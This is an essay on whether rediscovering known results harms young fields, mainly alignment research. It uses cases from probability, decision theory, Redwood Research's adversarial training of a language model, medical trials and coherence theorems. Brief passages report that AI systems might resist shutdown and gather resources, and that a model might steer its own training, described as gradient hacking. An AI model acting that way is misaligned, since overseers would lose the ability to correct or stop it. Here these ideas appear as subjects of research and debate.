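# Whether independent rediscovery of known results harms or helps a young research field

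## What counts as independent rediscovery, and why is it common in young fields?

Independent rediscovery happens when a researcher reaches a known result without having learned it from earlier work. It occurs in every science, but young fields seem especially prone to it because their researchers take up questions that older disciplines have partly answered, often in different terms, and few of these researchers trained in those disciplines. Critics say that rediscovery duplicates work and that newcomers miss existing proofs and counterexamples. Defenders answer that a fresh derivation sometimes yields a better formulation, or a use that the first discoverer had no reason to look for.

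It is often hard to say whether a given case counts at all. A small example comes from LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave that name to a rule about belief: before you look at a piece of evidence, the average of the beliefs you might hold afterwards must equal the belief you hold now. Write H for a hypothesis and D for the event that the evidence turns up:

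P(H) = P(H | D) · P(D) + P(H | not D) · P(not D)

Yudkowsky illustrated the rule with witch trials. In 1631, the priest Friedrich Spee described how accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life as proof too, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good. This reasoning breaks the rule, because if fear in prison raises the probability of guilt, calm must lower it.

Probability courses teach a more general statement, the law of iterated expectations:

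E[Y] = E[ E[Y | X] ]

In words, the expected value of Y equals the average, over all possible values of X, of the expected value of Y given X. Y can be any quantity with an expected value. A 2018 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture introduces the law with the example of a forecaster who has to predict February's sales at the start of the year. Yudkowsky's rule is the case where Y is 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false, and X records whether D turned up. The expected value of Y is then the probability that Y equals 1, so the left side becomes P(H) and the right side becomes the weighted sum above.

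In an October 2024 thread on the EA Forum (the effective altruism movement's discussion site) titled *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent?*, Arepo (2024) asked readers to match the community's concepts with academic ones and proposed collecting the answers in a shared database. Karthik Tadepalli nominated conservation of expected evidence as a restatement of the law of iterated expectations. He allowed that one could call it an intuitive application of the law, but complained that neither the original post on the concept nor its comments acknowledged the law, and that Yudkowsky had treated the result as a consequence of Bayesianism when it follows from the axioms of probability. Ben Millwood had already used the same example to argue the other side. He was sure that nobody on LessWrong had derived the theorem from basic principles, and he called the case "rebranding the wheel", which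 may create a jargon barrier but doesn't show ignorance of probability theory.

The comments from 2007 mostly favour Millwood. A sceptic whom others addressed as Barkley searched for the new name, found only Yudkowsky's blog, and concluded that Yudkowsky was asserting a law "that nobody else is aware of". Yudkowsky replied that he was coining a phrase and was certainly not the first to point out the law. Luke Muehlhauser's *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012), which matched Yudkowsky's essays with the professional literature, lists this one among those whose content readers could find in any textbook on Bayesian probability. So this looks like renaming by someone who knew that the idea had a history. Tadepalli's point about the missing reference still stands. Barkley knew some Bayesian statistics but, finding the name nowhere else, took a textbook theorem for one man's doubtful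 invention. LessWrong's wiki entry, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, now gives "law of iterated expectations" as another name for it.

Readers have also had to correct the misreading that the rule means you can never predict which way your belief will move. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) gives the example of a universal law that you already mostly believe. If you give the law a probability of 0.90 and think there is a 2% chance that the next observation is a counterexample, your belief will rise to about 0.918 without a counterexample and drop to zero with one. You can therefore be 98% sure that your belief will rise, even though its expected value is still 0.90.

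### What rediscovery is not

People use "reinventing the wheel" for at least five different things. Here it means late rediscovery, in which a researcher works out a result without knowing that it is already in print. Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's rule for choosing well when others can predict your choice, is a better example than conservation of expected evidence. Muehlhauser pointed out that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had begun publishing a very similar procedure in 2003, about six years before Yudkowsky. Both start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. They add a node for the agent's own deliberation, cut that node off from its causes, and pick the option with the highest expected utility. Muehlhauser did not think Yudkowsky had encountered Spohn's work, and he saw major differences in the two theories' motivations and development.

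Simultaneous discovery differs from late rediscovery because there is no published result to look up. Newton and Leibniz each developed the calculus before the other had published it, so a literature review would not have spared either of them the work. Sociologists count both kinds as multiple discovery, but only in late rediscovery can we ask whether the later researcher should have read the earlier work.

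Renaming changes only an idea's label. In deliberate reframing, someone who knows the original idea restates it in new concepts, hoping to make it easier to teach or apply. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. For example, "Moloch" is the community's name for situations in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. In Arepo's thread, a user called Linch first described it as a fanciful term for coordination traps, and later that day as the same problem seen "from a different angle, and hopefully a pedagogically better one". Others in the thread disagreed about what the original was. Arepo proposed the tragedy of the commons, and another user preferred "coordination failure due to positional arms race".

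Replication differs from rediscovery in that the researcher knows the earlier result and repeats the work to check whether it holds. A rediscovery can also confirm a result, but by accident, and nobody benefits from the confirmation until someone notices that the two results are the same.

The distinctions matter because they determine what to credit for a benefit. If "Moloch" has helped people see coordination failures, the credit goes to the restatement, which a writer consulting a game theory textbook could have produced just as well. The claim that not knowing the original helps is much stronger, because it requires a benefit that such a writer would have missed. Only late rediscoveries can provide evidence for it.

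Some accusations of reinvention are wrong, sometimes because the supposed original is about something else. One user in the same thread accused a popular post on economic growth in poor countries of reinventing development economics; another counted 11 mentions of development economics in it. A third suspected that "moral circle" duplicated work in psychology, and learned that the philosopher Peter Singer had coined the term in 1981. Users also disagreed about whether research on human extinction repeats what insurers and government disaster planners already do. Robi Rahman had looked into those fields and reported that they covered far smaller catastrophes, while Arepo thought the overlap depended on how much weight one gives to the distant future.

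### Alignment research and its forums

Charges of this kind come up often in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Part of the reason is that its researchers publish much of their work as posts on LessWrong, the EA Forum or the more selective Alignment Forum. Anyone can read these posts and members can comment on them, but no referee reviews them before they are published.

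Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. They found that the field's yearly output had grown from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Forum posts usually had one or a few authors. In the most theoretical part of the field, which they labelled alignment foundations, a few people wrote a disproportionate share of the work.

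The ratio of three posts to one paper is less reliable than it looks. The team compiled the arXiv list by extending earlier bibliographies by hand, and the number of papers on it drops suspiciously after 2019. A classifier they trained to find missing papers picked out another 4,621 from arXiv's AI section. It was only moderately accurate, so many of those may not belong, but the field was clearly publishing more outside its forums than the headline figures suggest. All the counts also stop in the spring of 2022. They do support the narrower point that theoretical work, which an older discipline is most likely to have done first, was the most likely to skip refereeing.

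A long-standing complaint is that forum writers don't survey the literature or face outside criticism. A commenter on Muehlhauser's list, writing as Thrasymachus, gave free will as an example. He said LessWrong's members treated the problem as solved based on posts that merely explained compatibilism, the view that free will and determinism can both be true. He could find no discussion above undergraduate level, no treatment of the common objections, and no engagement with any philosopher who argued the other way. Critics have since made similar complaints about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations.

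Muehlhauser was milder. He thought that most of the content of Yudkowsky's essays was probably original, and he attributed the scarcity of citations to writing style and a preference for working out philosophy alone. But he expected the lack of citations to mislead some readers into thinking the views more eccentric than they were, and others into thinking them more original. The forums do offer criticism, and Barkley and others argued with Yudkowsky at length. But comments come from whoever happens to be reading. According to Tadepalli, nobody commenting on the 2007 post gave the law's standard name, which a referee from statistics would probably have supplied.

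### Why young fields rediscover

Students in an old discipline take standard courses that give them a rough overview of what is already known. Alignment research had no such overview. Kirchner and colleagues remarked that the field had no accepted division into subfields, and that its quick exchange of ideas across many media made it hard for newcomers to navigate. Newcomers who struggle to find last year's work in their own field will have even more trouble finding results from other disciplines.

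Rediscovery is more likely when a field draws on many disciplines. To match one author's essays with existing work, Muehlhauser had to cite textbooks and papers in evolutionary biology, quantum physics, probability, the psychology of bias, metaethics, decision theory and neuroeconomics. Nobody trains in all seven, so even an author who is well read in three of them will rediscover things in the other four.

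Differences in vocabulary then hide work that a search might have found. Spohn wrote of "intention nodes" where Yudkowsky wrote of "logical nodes", so a search for either phrase would miss the other man's work. Shared words can also mislead. In the argument under Yudkowsky's post, Barkley took "normative" to concern values, while Yudkowsky meant the way a correct reasoner would update. Another reader explained that researchers on heuristics and biases use the word in Yudkowsky's sense, and that he knew of no one else who did. A catchy new name can also replace an old one, even for people who learned the old one first. Linch admitted that he often could not recall the academic term for an idea because the community's own jargon stuck better. Newcomers who learn only the jargon don't know the terms they need to find the earlier literature, which makes them more likely to rediscover its results.

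Work habits also contribute to rediscovery. Some mentors advise newcomers to start a project early and read as the project demands. This gets people doing research sooner, but they then search for prior work when they know least about what to search for. Muehlhauser doubted that tracking down references would have been a good use of Yudkowsky's time, and mentioned that compiling his own list had taken little effort because he had merely gone through what he already knew. Finding references takes much less effort for someone who has already read the literature, and a young field has few such people.

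The last item on such lists is usually that people make their names with new ideas rather than reviews of old ones. The forums offer mixed evidence on this. Among the posts that link back to *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Muehlhauser's list has the third-highest score, at 254 points, while Arepo's thread has 28. Readers evidently reward this work when someone does it well, but few people seem to do it.

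Some of this also happens outside alignment research and outside forums. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) uses "citational amnesia" for the tendency to cite too little of the relevant older work, an idea that *Citation Amnesia* (2024), a comparison of 20 fields, traces back to Garfield in 1980. In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) examined the bibliographies of about 300,000 arXiv papers from 15 fields. In the AI subfields, the average age of a cited work fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022. They attributed this to the speed at which these fields produce new knowledge and saw no special bias against old work, which may well be right. With bibliographies this recent, an alignment researcher who reads new machine learning papers and follows up their references will seldom be led back very far, though this doesn't prove that anyone has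 overlooked an original result.

### Compared with what?

Judging a rediscovery requires guessing what would have happened without it. The researcher might have found the original result and learned it. In that case, the researcher spent time on an unnecessary derivation and missed any limits and counterexamples that came with the original, and the rediscovery should be credited only with what a well-read author would not have produced. This is the natural comparison for a result like the law of iterated expectations, which is taught in every introductory course and which any statistician could have named if asked.

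If nobody in the young field would have found the original, the field could only get the result by working it out again, and the hours spent doing so were necessary. Spohn's papers are a plausible example, since they were written in another discipline with a different vocabulary. The same reasoning applies to readers. Muehlhauser thought that Yudkowsky's essays often changed people more than the corresponding academic literature did, and someone who was never going to open a probability textbook would only have learned the law under its new name.

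Reading the older work first might also have kept the researcher from asking the question at all. They might have decided that the matter was closed, or adopted the older field's sense of which problems deserve attention. Only in this case could ignorance itself have been useful. Kirchner and colleagues lean towards a similar view when they suggest that the exploratory state of alignment research might be a strength, because exploration helps a field avoid ossifying. This is their opinion, and it would be difficult to test, since a project that nobody started leaves no record.

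## How much effort does rediscovery waste?

A researcher who needs a result can search the literature for it or work it out. Rediscovery wastes time only if searching would have been quicker, which depends on how long a search takes and how likely it is to succeed.

### To search or to derive

Let s be the cost of a search, p the chance that it finds the result, d the cost of deriving the result and l the cost of learning it from the source. Someone who goes straight to the derivation pays d. Someone who searches first always pays s, then pays l if the search succeeds and d if it fails, so the expected cost is

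s + p · l + (1 − p) · d

This comes to less than d when

p(d − l) > s

Suppose deriving a result takes six weeks, searching the literature for it takes one, and learning it from a paper takes another. If the researcher searches first, the whole job takes two weeks when the search succeeds and seven when it fails. With an even chance of success, that averages 4.5 weeks, compared with six for deriving the result without searching. With a 10% chance, the average rises to 6.5. Searching first saves time on average only if the chance of success is above 20%.

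A duplicated derivation therefore doesn't prove that someone made a bad decision. If ten researchers each skip a search that had a 10% chance of success, on average one of them will spend five weeks more than necessary on a result the search would have found, but together they will save ten weeks of searching. A critic who later finds the rediscovery will see the extra work but not the time saved.

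The probability p is the chance that the result is in print multiplied by the chance that a search would find it if it is. Suppose a researcher thinks it 50% likely that some economist has solved the problem, but only 20% likely that they would find the paper if so. Then p is 10%, and in the example above they should start deriving the result.

One example of rediscovery comes from transmit beamforming, in which an array of antennas steers a wireless signal towards one receiver while limiting the interference that reaches others. No solution is best at both, but a good rule of thumb is to start with the signal that best suits the intended receiver, then apply a correction calculated from the channels to the others. Björnson (2019), in *Reproducible Research*, reported that many authors had proposed this rule independently over two decades without citing one another. It had at least four names,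 including "transmit Wiener filter" and "signal-to-leakage-and-noise ratio beamforming". The earliest paper he had found was from 1995.

Björnson sympathised with the view that people should read more and write less, but didn't think doing so would solve the problem. The field's main database held thousands of papers on beamforming, and its search could match keywords but not assumptions or equations. Newer AI tools may do better. He admitted that he, like his colleagues, usually checked the last few years of a few venues and then built something new. He noted that beamforming has striking mathematical similarities to choosing a financial portfolio, so a solution might already be published in another field's journals.

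You can start work on the problem before choosing whether to search. Suppose a week of trying to derive the result teaches you enough about its form to raise p from 10% to 40%. If you search then, with five weeks of derivation left, the expected total is 5.4 weeks, which is less than for either deriving straight through or searching on the first day. This supports the advice to start a project early and read as the work requires, provided you do the reading.

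A good survey can shorten the search for everyone who comes later. If it matches a young field's terms with an older discipline's, and this cuts a search from a week to a day, searching saves time on average whenever p is above 4%. However, the person who writes the survey does the extra work, while other people save the time.

The calculation so far does not include what people learn by deriving a result themselves. Working through a proof can show you why each assumption is needed, and you may apply the result better afterwards. Let v be the number of weeks of later work that this extra understanding saves. Searching first then saves time overall when p(d − l − v) exceeds s. If the search has an even chance of success, a v of three weeks is enough to cancel its advantage.

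The value of v is easy to overestimate, because a researcher who finds the original can still set the paper aside, attempt the proof and then compare the two proofs, as students do with textbook exercises. So v should include only the understanding that someone would miss because they knew where the answer was. The calculation also leaves out the value of any limits and counterexamples that come with the original.

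### A few weeks at Redwood Research

There is a rough figure for the time one alignment project lost this way. Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in 2021, began with a project on adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a system fail and then training the system on them. Redwood wanted a language model that never continued a text with someone being injured. In September 2022 its staff wrote that they had fallen well short of this goal and still found failures by sampling prompts at random.

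The following spring, anonymous critics on the EA Forum called this outcome unsurprising. Hundreds or even thousands of machine learning researchers had spent almost a decade on defences against adversarial inputs, with similar results. The critics thought a more thorough literature review and some conversations with specialists would probably have saved considerable time and money.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, disagreed with much of this. He thought the problem was a good one to pick, and said that people had warned him off many of his own most successful projects because they expected them to fail. But he agreed with part of the criticism of the follow-up work, in which Redwood tried simpler versions of the problem after publishing its first paper. The team gave up after several months, and he thought it should have been able to make that decision in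 one or two. "Some of the slowness was indeed due to unfamiliarity with the literature," he wrote. His example was being stuck "for a few weeks" on something "isomorphic to a standard gradient hacking issue".

"Isomorphic" means having the same structure. Steinhardt didn't explain "gradient hacking", which alignment writers normally use for a model that steers its own training. Given the topic, he may have meant one of the known ways gradients mislead people who test a model's defences. He was "not 100% certain", but his impression was that the episode had made Redwood care quite a bit more about related literature. He guessed that the team would be a lot faster a second time, "although still with room to improve".

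This is good evidence that ignorance of the literature did some harm, since it comes from an adviser who was otherwise defending the project. It is weaker evidence about strict rediscovery, because Steinhardt described an obstacle that other people already understood and didn't say that the team had worked out a known result. It is also unclear how easily a search would have helped. If the problem had the same structure as a standard one but looked different, the team would have needed to recognise it before they could look it up. Asking a specialist might have been quicker than reading.

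The critics conceded that more reading beforehand might lead researchers to dismiss ideas too easily, and so experiment and learn less. Steinhardt similarly said that a random machine learning researcher would have called the original goal infeasible, but that he wouldn't have treated this as a reason to drop it. A literature search can therefore set research back by more than the week it takes if it leads someone to drop a project that would have worked.

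### Do alignment researchers build on each other?

In a 2023 LessWrong post, Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the broader complaint that alignment researchers don't "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. He wrote that each skilled newcomer with their own vision seemed to set off in a new direction, so adding a third or fourth such person did little to speed up the first two. He had tried several ways to get people to lead research in the same direction and had failed.

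In what Soares called a crappy toy model, every approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study, so adding approaches never brings the solution closer than 30 years from the first start. One reader objected to the fixed period. If each project instead has the same chance of success in any year, with an average wait of 30 years, the first success among n independent projects comes after 30/n years on average. Six projects would need five years on average, just as if six people had shared one project with no loss of efficiency. Another reader pointed out that Soares is still right if every approach needs some minimum time. If 20 of the 30 years are unavoidable, six projects reduce the average only to about 22 years.

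Researchers can fail to build on each other's work without duplicating it. Six people who go in six directions, for example, may help each other very little but repeat nothing. The commenter who came closest to alleging rediscovery mostly blamed the subject, but also partly blamed the culture of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. His example was the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who explains perception and action as forms of prediction. If alignment researchers had built on it, he wrote, their understanding of agency and predictive systems "could have advanced several years faster". He said they preferred to reinvent things and formalise their own methods because this was more fun and earned more karma, the points that readers award to posts. In academia, he argued, researchers who could build on earlier work but don't will fail to get published, even if their version is slightly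 more elegant.

Several years is far more than Redwood's few weeks, but it is one person's guess about what would have happened otherwise, and he didn't explain how he reached it. He is also more optimistic about academia than Björnson is. Researchers kept giving the beamforming rule new names even though their field had refereed journals and a searchable database, so referees evidently don't always notice rediscoveries.

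Other participants attributed the lack of stacking to the subject alone. Soares himself thought the field was doing nothing particularly wrong. In his view, the space of possible approaches is very broad, few people have an intuition worth following, and each new intuition tends to point somewhere else. Several commenters recommended exploring widely first and concentrating on the best directions later. One outsider suggested that a field is crowded when most people in it routinely find that someone has already looked at their ideas, and guessed that alignment was still sparse. But people only find this out if they search the literature, so a field that rarely does so would seem sparse even if it were crowded.

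Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the total duplicated effort in alignment research, although critics have pointed to individual cases, notably in interpretability. The closest evidence is on who cites whom. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Roytburg and Miller that AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers each tend to cite their own side. Groups that don't read each other could easily repeat each other's work, but they could also be working on different problems, and it's impossible to tell which from citation counts.

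### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have measured repeated work much more carefully. Clinical trials are easier to match than theories, because two trials of the same drug for the same disease clearly address similar questions. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of such trials, have also already grouped them.

In *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, Robinson and Goodman (2011) measured how much earlier research new trials cite. They grouped 1,523 trials from 1963 to 2004 using 227 meta-analyses published in 2004, then checked whether each trial report cited the trials in its group that had appeared more than a year before it. The median report cited 21% of them. Among the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 23% cited none and another 23% cited only one. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many there were to cite.

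They could not tell why authors left trials out, and some authors may have taken the missing trials into account when planning their own. Only authors who didn't know of the earlier trials could have made a rediscovery, and *Science News*, reporting on an early version of the work, said these authors may have spent money and exposed patients to risk for nothing. It said authors who knew and kept quiet were making themselves look like pioneers.

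Practice has improved since then, at least by a related measure. In *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) examined 4,003 trials for which a relevant review by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, had been available for at least two years. The share that cited any relevant systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007–08 to 71.8% in 2020–21. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure, since a trial that cites one thorough review and no individual trials would score well on this measure but poorly in the 2011 study. Trials in journals that explicitly required such a citation were not detectably more likely to include one than other trials.

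The number of studies run after the evidence became conclusive is a more direct measure of waste than citations. *Research Waste in Randomised Control Trials of Spinal Manipulative Therapy* (2026) counted these studies for a treatment for chronic low back pain. The analysis combined the trials in date order, using a strict threshold that allows for repeated checking, and the evidence crossed that threshold in early 2002. In the most striking comparison, of patients' ability to function after one month, researchers ran another 28 trials with 3,097 participants, the latest in 2024. However, the analysis did not account for the risk of bias in the trials, and if the early ones were poor, there may have been good reason to run more.

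The greatest harm to patients appears in a study of heart attack trials by Jia, Liang and colleagues (2023), *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials*. They found 983 trials in mainland China that compared a now standard treatment, such as reopening the blocked artery, with a placebo or no treatment. They classed 775 of these (79%) as redundant because those trials were still recruiting patients a year after national guidelines had made the treatment routine. All 775 concluded that the treatment worked, and the 2019 Chinese guideline cited none of them. The team estimated that the 18,819 control patients in the redundant trials suffered 3,305 additional cardiac events, including 1,091 deaths, because they did not get the treatment.

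Those totals are less certain than they look, since only half of the redundant trials reported such events as an outcome and nearly all of those had a high risk of bias. Many of the researchers running the trials may also have known that the treatments worked, since national guidelines already recommended them and it is hard to believe that so many cardiologists had missed the guidelines. The team did not establish why the trials were repeated, but much of the waste may have come from deliberate repetition, which a better search would not have prevented.

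The history of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in surgery, makes it harder to say when a question is closed. According to Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, a 2005 analysis by Dean Fergusson and colleagues showed that researchers had kept running controlled trials of the drug long after strong evidence had accumulated that it substantially reduced the need for transfusions. Yet *Regulatory decisions pertaining to aprotinin may be putting patients at risk* (Hébert, Fergusson and colleagues, 2014) recounts that aprotinin left the world market in October 2007, even though it and two alternative drugs had all proved better than placebo at reducing transfusions.

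The remaining question was how aprotinin compared with those alternatives. Fergusson and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Aprotinin and Lysine Analogues in High-Risk Cardiac Surgery*, reported that 6.0% of the patients on aprotinin died within 30 days, against 3.9% and 4.0% on the other two drugs. They concluded that surgeons should not use it in high-risk heart operations. Another placebo trial would have added little to what doctors knew about transfusions, but comparing aprotinin with other drugs changed the advice. Counting redundant work therefore requires first deciding which question the earlier work had answered.

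None of these percentages carries over to alignment theory. A repeated trial puts patients at risk, and those in the control group may go without a treatment that works. Deriving a result again takes some of one person's time, and that person may understand the result better for having done it. Searching for earlier work is also easier for a trial's designers, who know the names of the drug and the disease (so p is high and s is low), than for a theorist, who may not know which discipline to search. Duplicating theory therefore does less harm than duplicating a trial, but is harder to avoid. Experimental alignment work lies in between. Redwood's lost weeks harmed no patients but used up a salaried team's time.

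## What is lost when a result is separated from its proofs and counterexamples?

Researchers who rederive a known result spend time on it and also miss what is already known about when it holds. In an old field, the proof shows where each assumption is needed, and later authors have usually tried to drop some of the assumptions and published the counterexamples that stopped them. A surveyor who adds up the angles of many triangular fields will conclude that they always come to 180 degrees. A geometry textbook gives the same figure but adds that the surface must be flat, so its reader knows not to use it for a triangle that spans an ocean.

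People can lose a result's proofs and counterexamples in two ways. A rediscoverer may reach the conclusion without noticing an assumption. Someone else may know that a famous theorem exists and repeat its conclusion from a summary, without reading the conditions. The second person hasn't rediscovered anything and may be worse off than the rediscoverer, who has at least worked through an argument. The best-documented case in alignment research includes both kinds of loss.

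### A claim about sure losses

An agent that maximises expected utility gives every outcome a number, its utility, weights it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. For years alignment writers argued that any other kind of agent is open to a sure loss, meaning that some series of choices would leave it worse off by its own standards than another series it could have chosen. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, stated roughly this claim, with the caveat that the losing situations may never arise. She also warned that she hadn't read everything on the topic "even in the LessWrong community, let alone more broadly".

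If capable AI systems avoid sure losses, and only expected utility maximisers can avoid them, then capable AI systems will be expected utility maximisers. From this, writers inferred that such systems would gather resources and resist shutdown.

The field called the results behind the claim "coherence theorems". Posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley looked up each result that people had cited and found that none of them proved it. The best known is the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. An agent's preferences fit some expected utility maximiser if and only if they meet four conditions:

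- Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

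The theorem doesn't mention losses. The other results fall short in different ways:

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem, Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Preferences that meet a list of conditions fit an expected utility maximiser | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | Any limit on preferences |
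| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Losses and preferences |
| Complete class theorem | If no other policy beats an agent's policy, it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A proof of completeness and transitivity, which the theorem assumes |

Thornley traced the claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility from a lack of "vulnerabilities" instead of from axioms. By Thornley's account, Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity. He presented his argument about risk as a simpler version of one the economist Green published in 1987. But Green had assumed every condition except independence, and had claimed "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence. Omohundro knew the original theorem and cited Green, so this was misuse of a known result and not a rediscovery.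 Later writers repeated the conclusion, and Thornley thought the error had gone uncorrected for more than a decade.

### How an agent with incomplete preferences avoids the loss

An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Completeness rules out preferential gaps. In Thornley's examples, if you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot makes you prefer it. But you may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Completeness sounds harmless because an agent that has to choose between two things will end up with one of them, even if it has no preference.

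A money pump is a series of trades that an agent is willing to make but that leaves it worse off than it could have been. Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but can't rank B against either. It starts with A+ and swaps it for B, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. Then it swaps B for A, for the same reason. The agent has lost a dollar, even if it knew about both offers from the start. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997.

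However, the agent didn't have to make both trades. Thornley proposed a rule that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule can swap A+ for B, but will then refuse A. It avoids the loss even though its preferences are still incomplete. No utility function fits them, because B would need the same utility as both A+ and A, while A+ would need a higher utility than A.

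Thornley also proved that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule excludes Y, because Y is worse than X, so the agent has to take Z. This goes against its preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then both Y and Z are worse than X, and an agent that saw them coming would not have turned down X. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, and that the agent knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

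A reader found a case in which following the rule is a mistake. Suppose you hold a ticket that pays $200 or nothing on a coin toss. You turn down $50 for it and lose the toss. Someone then offers you $49 for the worthless ticket. The rule forbids you to accept, because $49 is less than the $50 you turned down. Thornley accepted the counterexample and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning down the earlier offer.

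There is a stronger argument for completeness. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments in 2022, after most of the forum posts that Thornley criticised. As Thornley summarises it, Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. By the second trade A+ is out of reach, so taking A instead of B can't be irrational. But the two trades together are irrational, because the agent ends with A when it could have had A+. Gustafsson also assumes that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice, so the first trade must be irrational. He concludes that a rational agent would keep A+ and never reach the choice between B and A. He then uses this conclusion to build a second pump, in which an agent with incomplete preferences has to take a loss.

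Thornley's rule conflicts with the first assumption because it makes the agent's choice depend on options it has passed up. Gustafsson would call such an agent irrational. But the alignment argument is a prediction about what advanced AI systems will do, so it needs a different premise, that these systems will ignore options they have passed up. Thornley saw little reason to expect this, since remembering those options protects the agent without compromising its preferences.

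One of his readers also doubted the principle behind the second pump. Suppose you have no preference between apples and bananas. The principle implies that you should take a banana now rather than wait for a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana, even though you could then choose the apple. The reader suspected that the principle's appeal came from treating things you can't compare as equally good.

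### The replies

Many replies were about the title. Commenters pointed out that the cited results are real theorems and do concern coherence in some sense. One compared the post to claiming that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem can fail. Thornley answered that people could use the term however they liked, but that no theorem on the list would support the argument.

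Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, he would charge it a penny for each swap around the circle. If it couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completed the circle, and he didn't expect the agent to object. He thought this argument and the complete class theorem were enough together.

Thornley replied that his rule gives the agent a reason to object. He added that a money pump against circular preferences rules them out but doesn't establish transitivity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but be unable to rank A against C. A reader tried to construct a money pump for this agent. Offered A or C, it might take C, pay a penny to swap C for B, then pay another to swap B for A. If the agent foresees these offers, it will take A at the start, but it will also pay a penny to do so, although it wouldn't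 need to pay if it faced fewer later offers. Thornley was inclined to call this behaviour irrational, though it isn't a sure loss. He also admitted he had become less confident that real AI systems would know their offers in advance.

Other readers asked how much the gap in the proof matters. One noted that an agent that remembers its choices and stays consistent with them will look more and more as if its preferences were complete. Thornley agreed that this would happen once the agent had faced a wide enough variety of choices, but said that might take a very long time or never happen. Another reader thought the most powerful agent you could build would probably be very close to an expected utility maximiser anyway. Thornley said this could well be right, but he was mainly arguing against the idea that an agent which starts out differently will turn itself into a maximiser to avoid losses.

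The counterexample invalidates a proof that many people thought they had, but it doesn't show that advanced AI will be safe, or even that it won't maximise expected utility. It also reopens research on incomplete preferences, which the supposed proof had discouraged. Thornley hopes to use such preferences in agents that accept shutdown.

### What Wentworth knew about the economics

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputed the claim on the same forum four years before Thornley did. He has also criticized the field's theory. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Nate Soares's reconstruction of a conversation with him, Wentworth's character complains that alignment researchers don't understand "the most basic theory of agents".

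In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth said he had wanted to model a financial market as an expected utility maximiser, since nobody can reliably extract free money from an ideal one. He then "ran across" a result called the non-existence of a representative agent and learned from it that even ideal markets don't maximise expected utility. He concluded that coherence theorems assume a system's preferences don't depend on how it reached its present state. Markets violate this assumption because trading changes which traders are rich.

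Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, reduced this to a problem of missing preferences. His example is an agent that won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. You can think of the agent as a committee of two, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushroom, each with a veto. He argued that such a committee can represent any set of preferences without cycles, and that it has finitely many members if there are finitely many options.

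Wentworth clearly knew some economics, and he named order dimension as the mathematical concept that gave him the number of committee members. But he doesn't seem to have known the economics of incomplete preferences, and two of his ideas look like true late rediscoveries. He defined a "weak utility" function as one that gives the better option a higher number whenever the agent has a preference, and said he knew of no standard term for it. Robert Aumann had used such functions in a 1962 paper on utility theory without completeness, and economists now call them Richter–Peleg utilities. Wentworth also assumed that an agent keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. Truman Bewley had made a similar assumption, which he called inertia, in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986).

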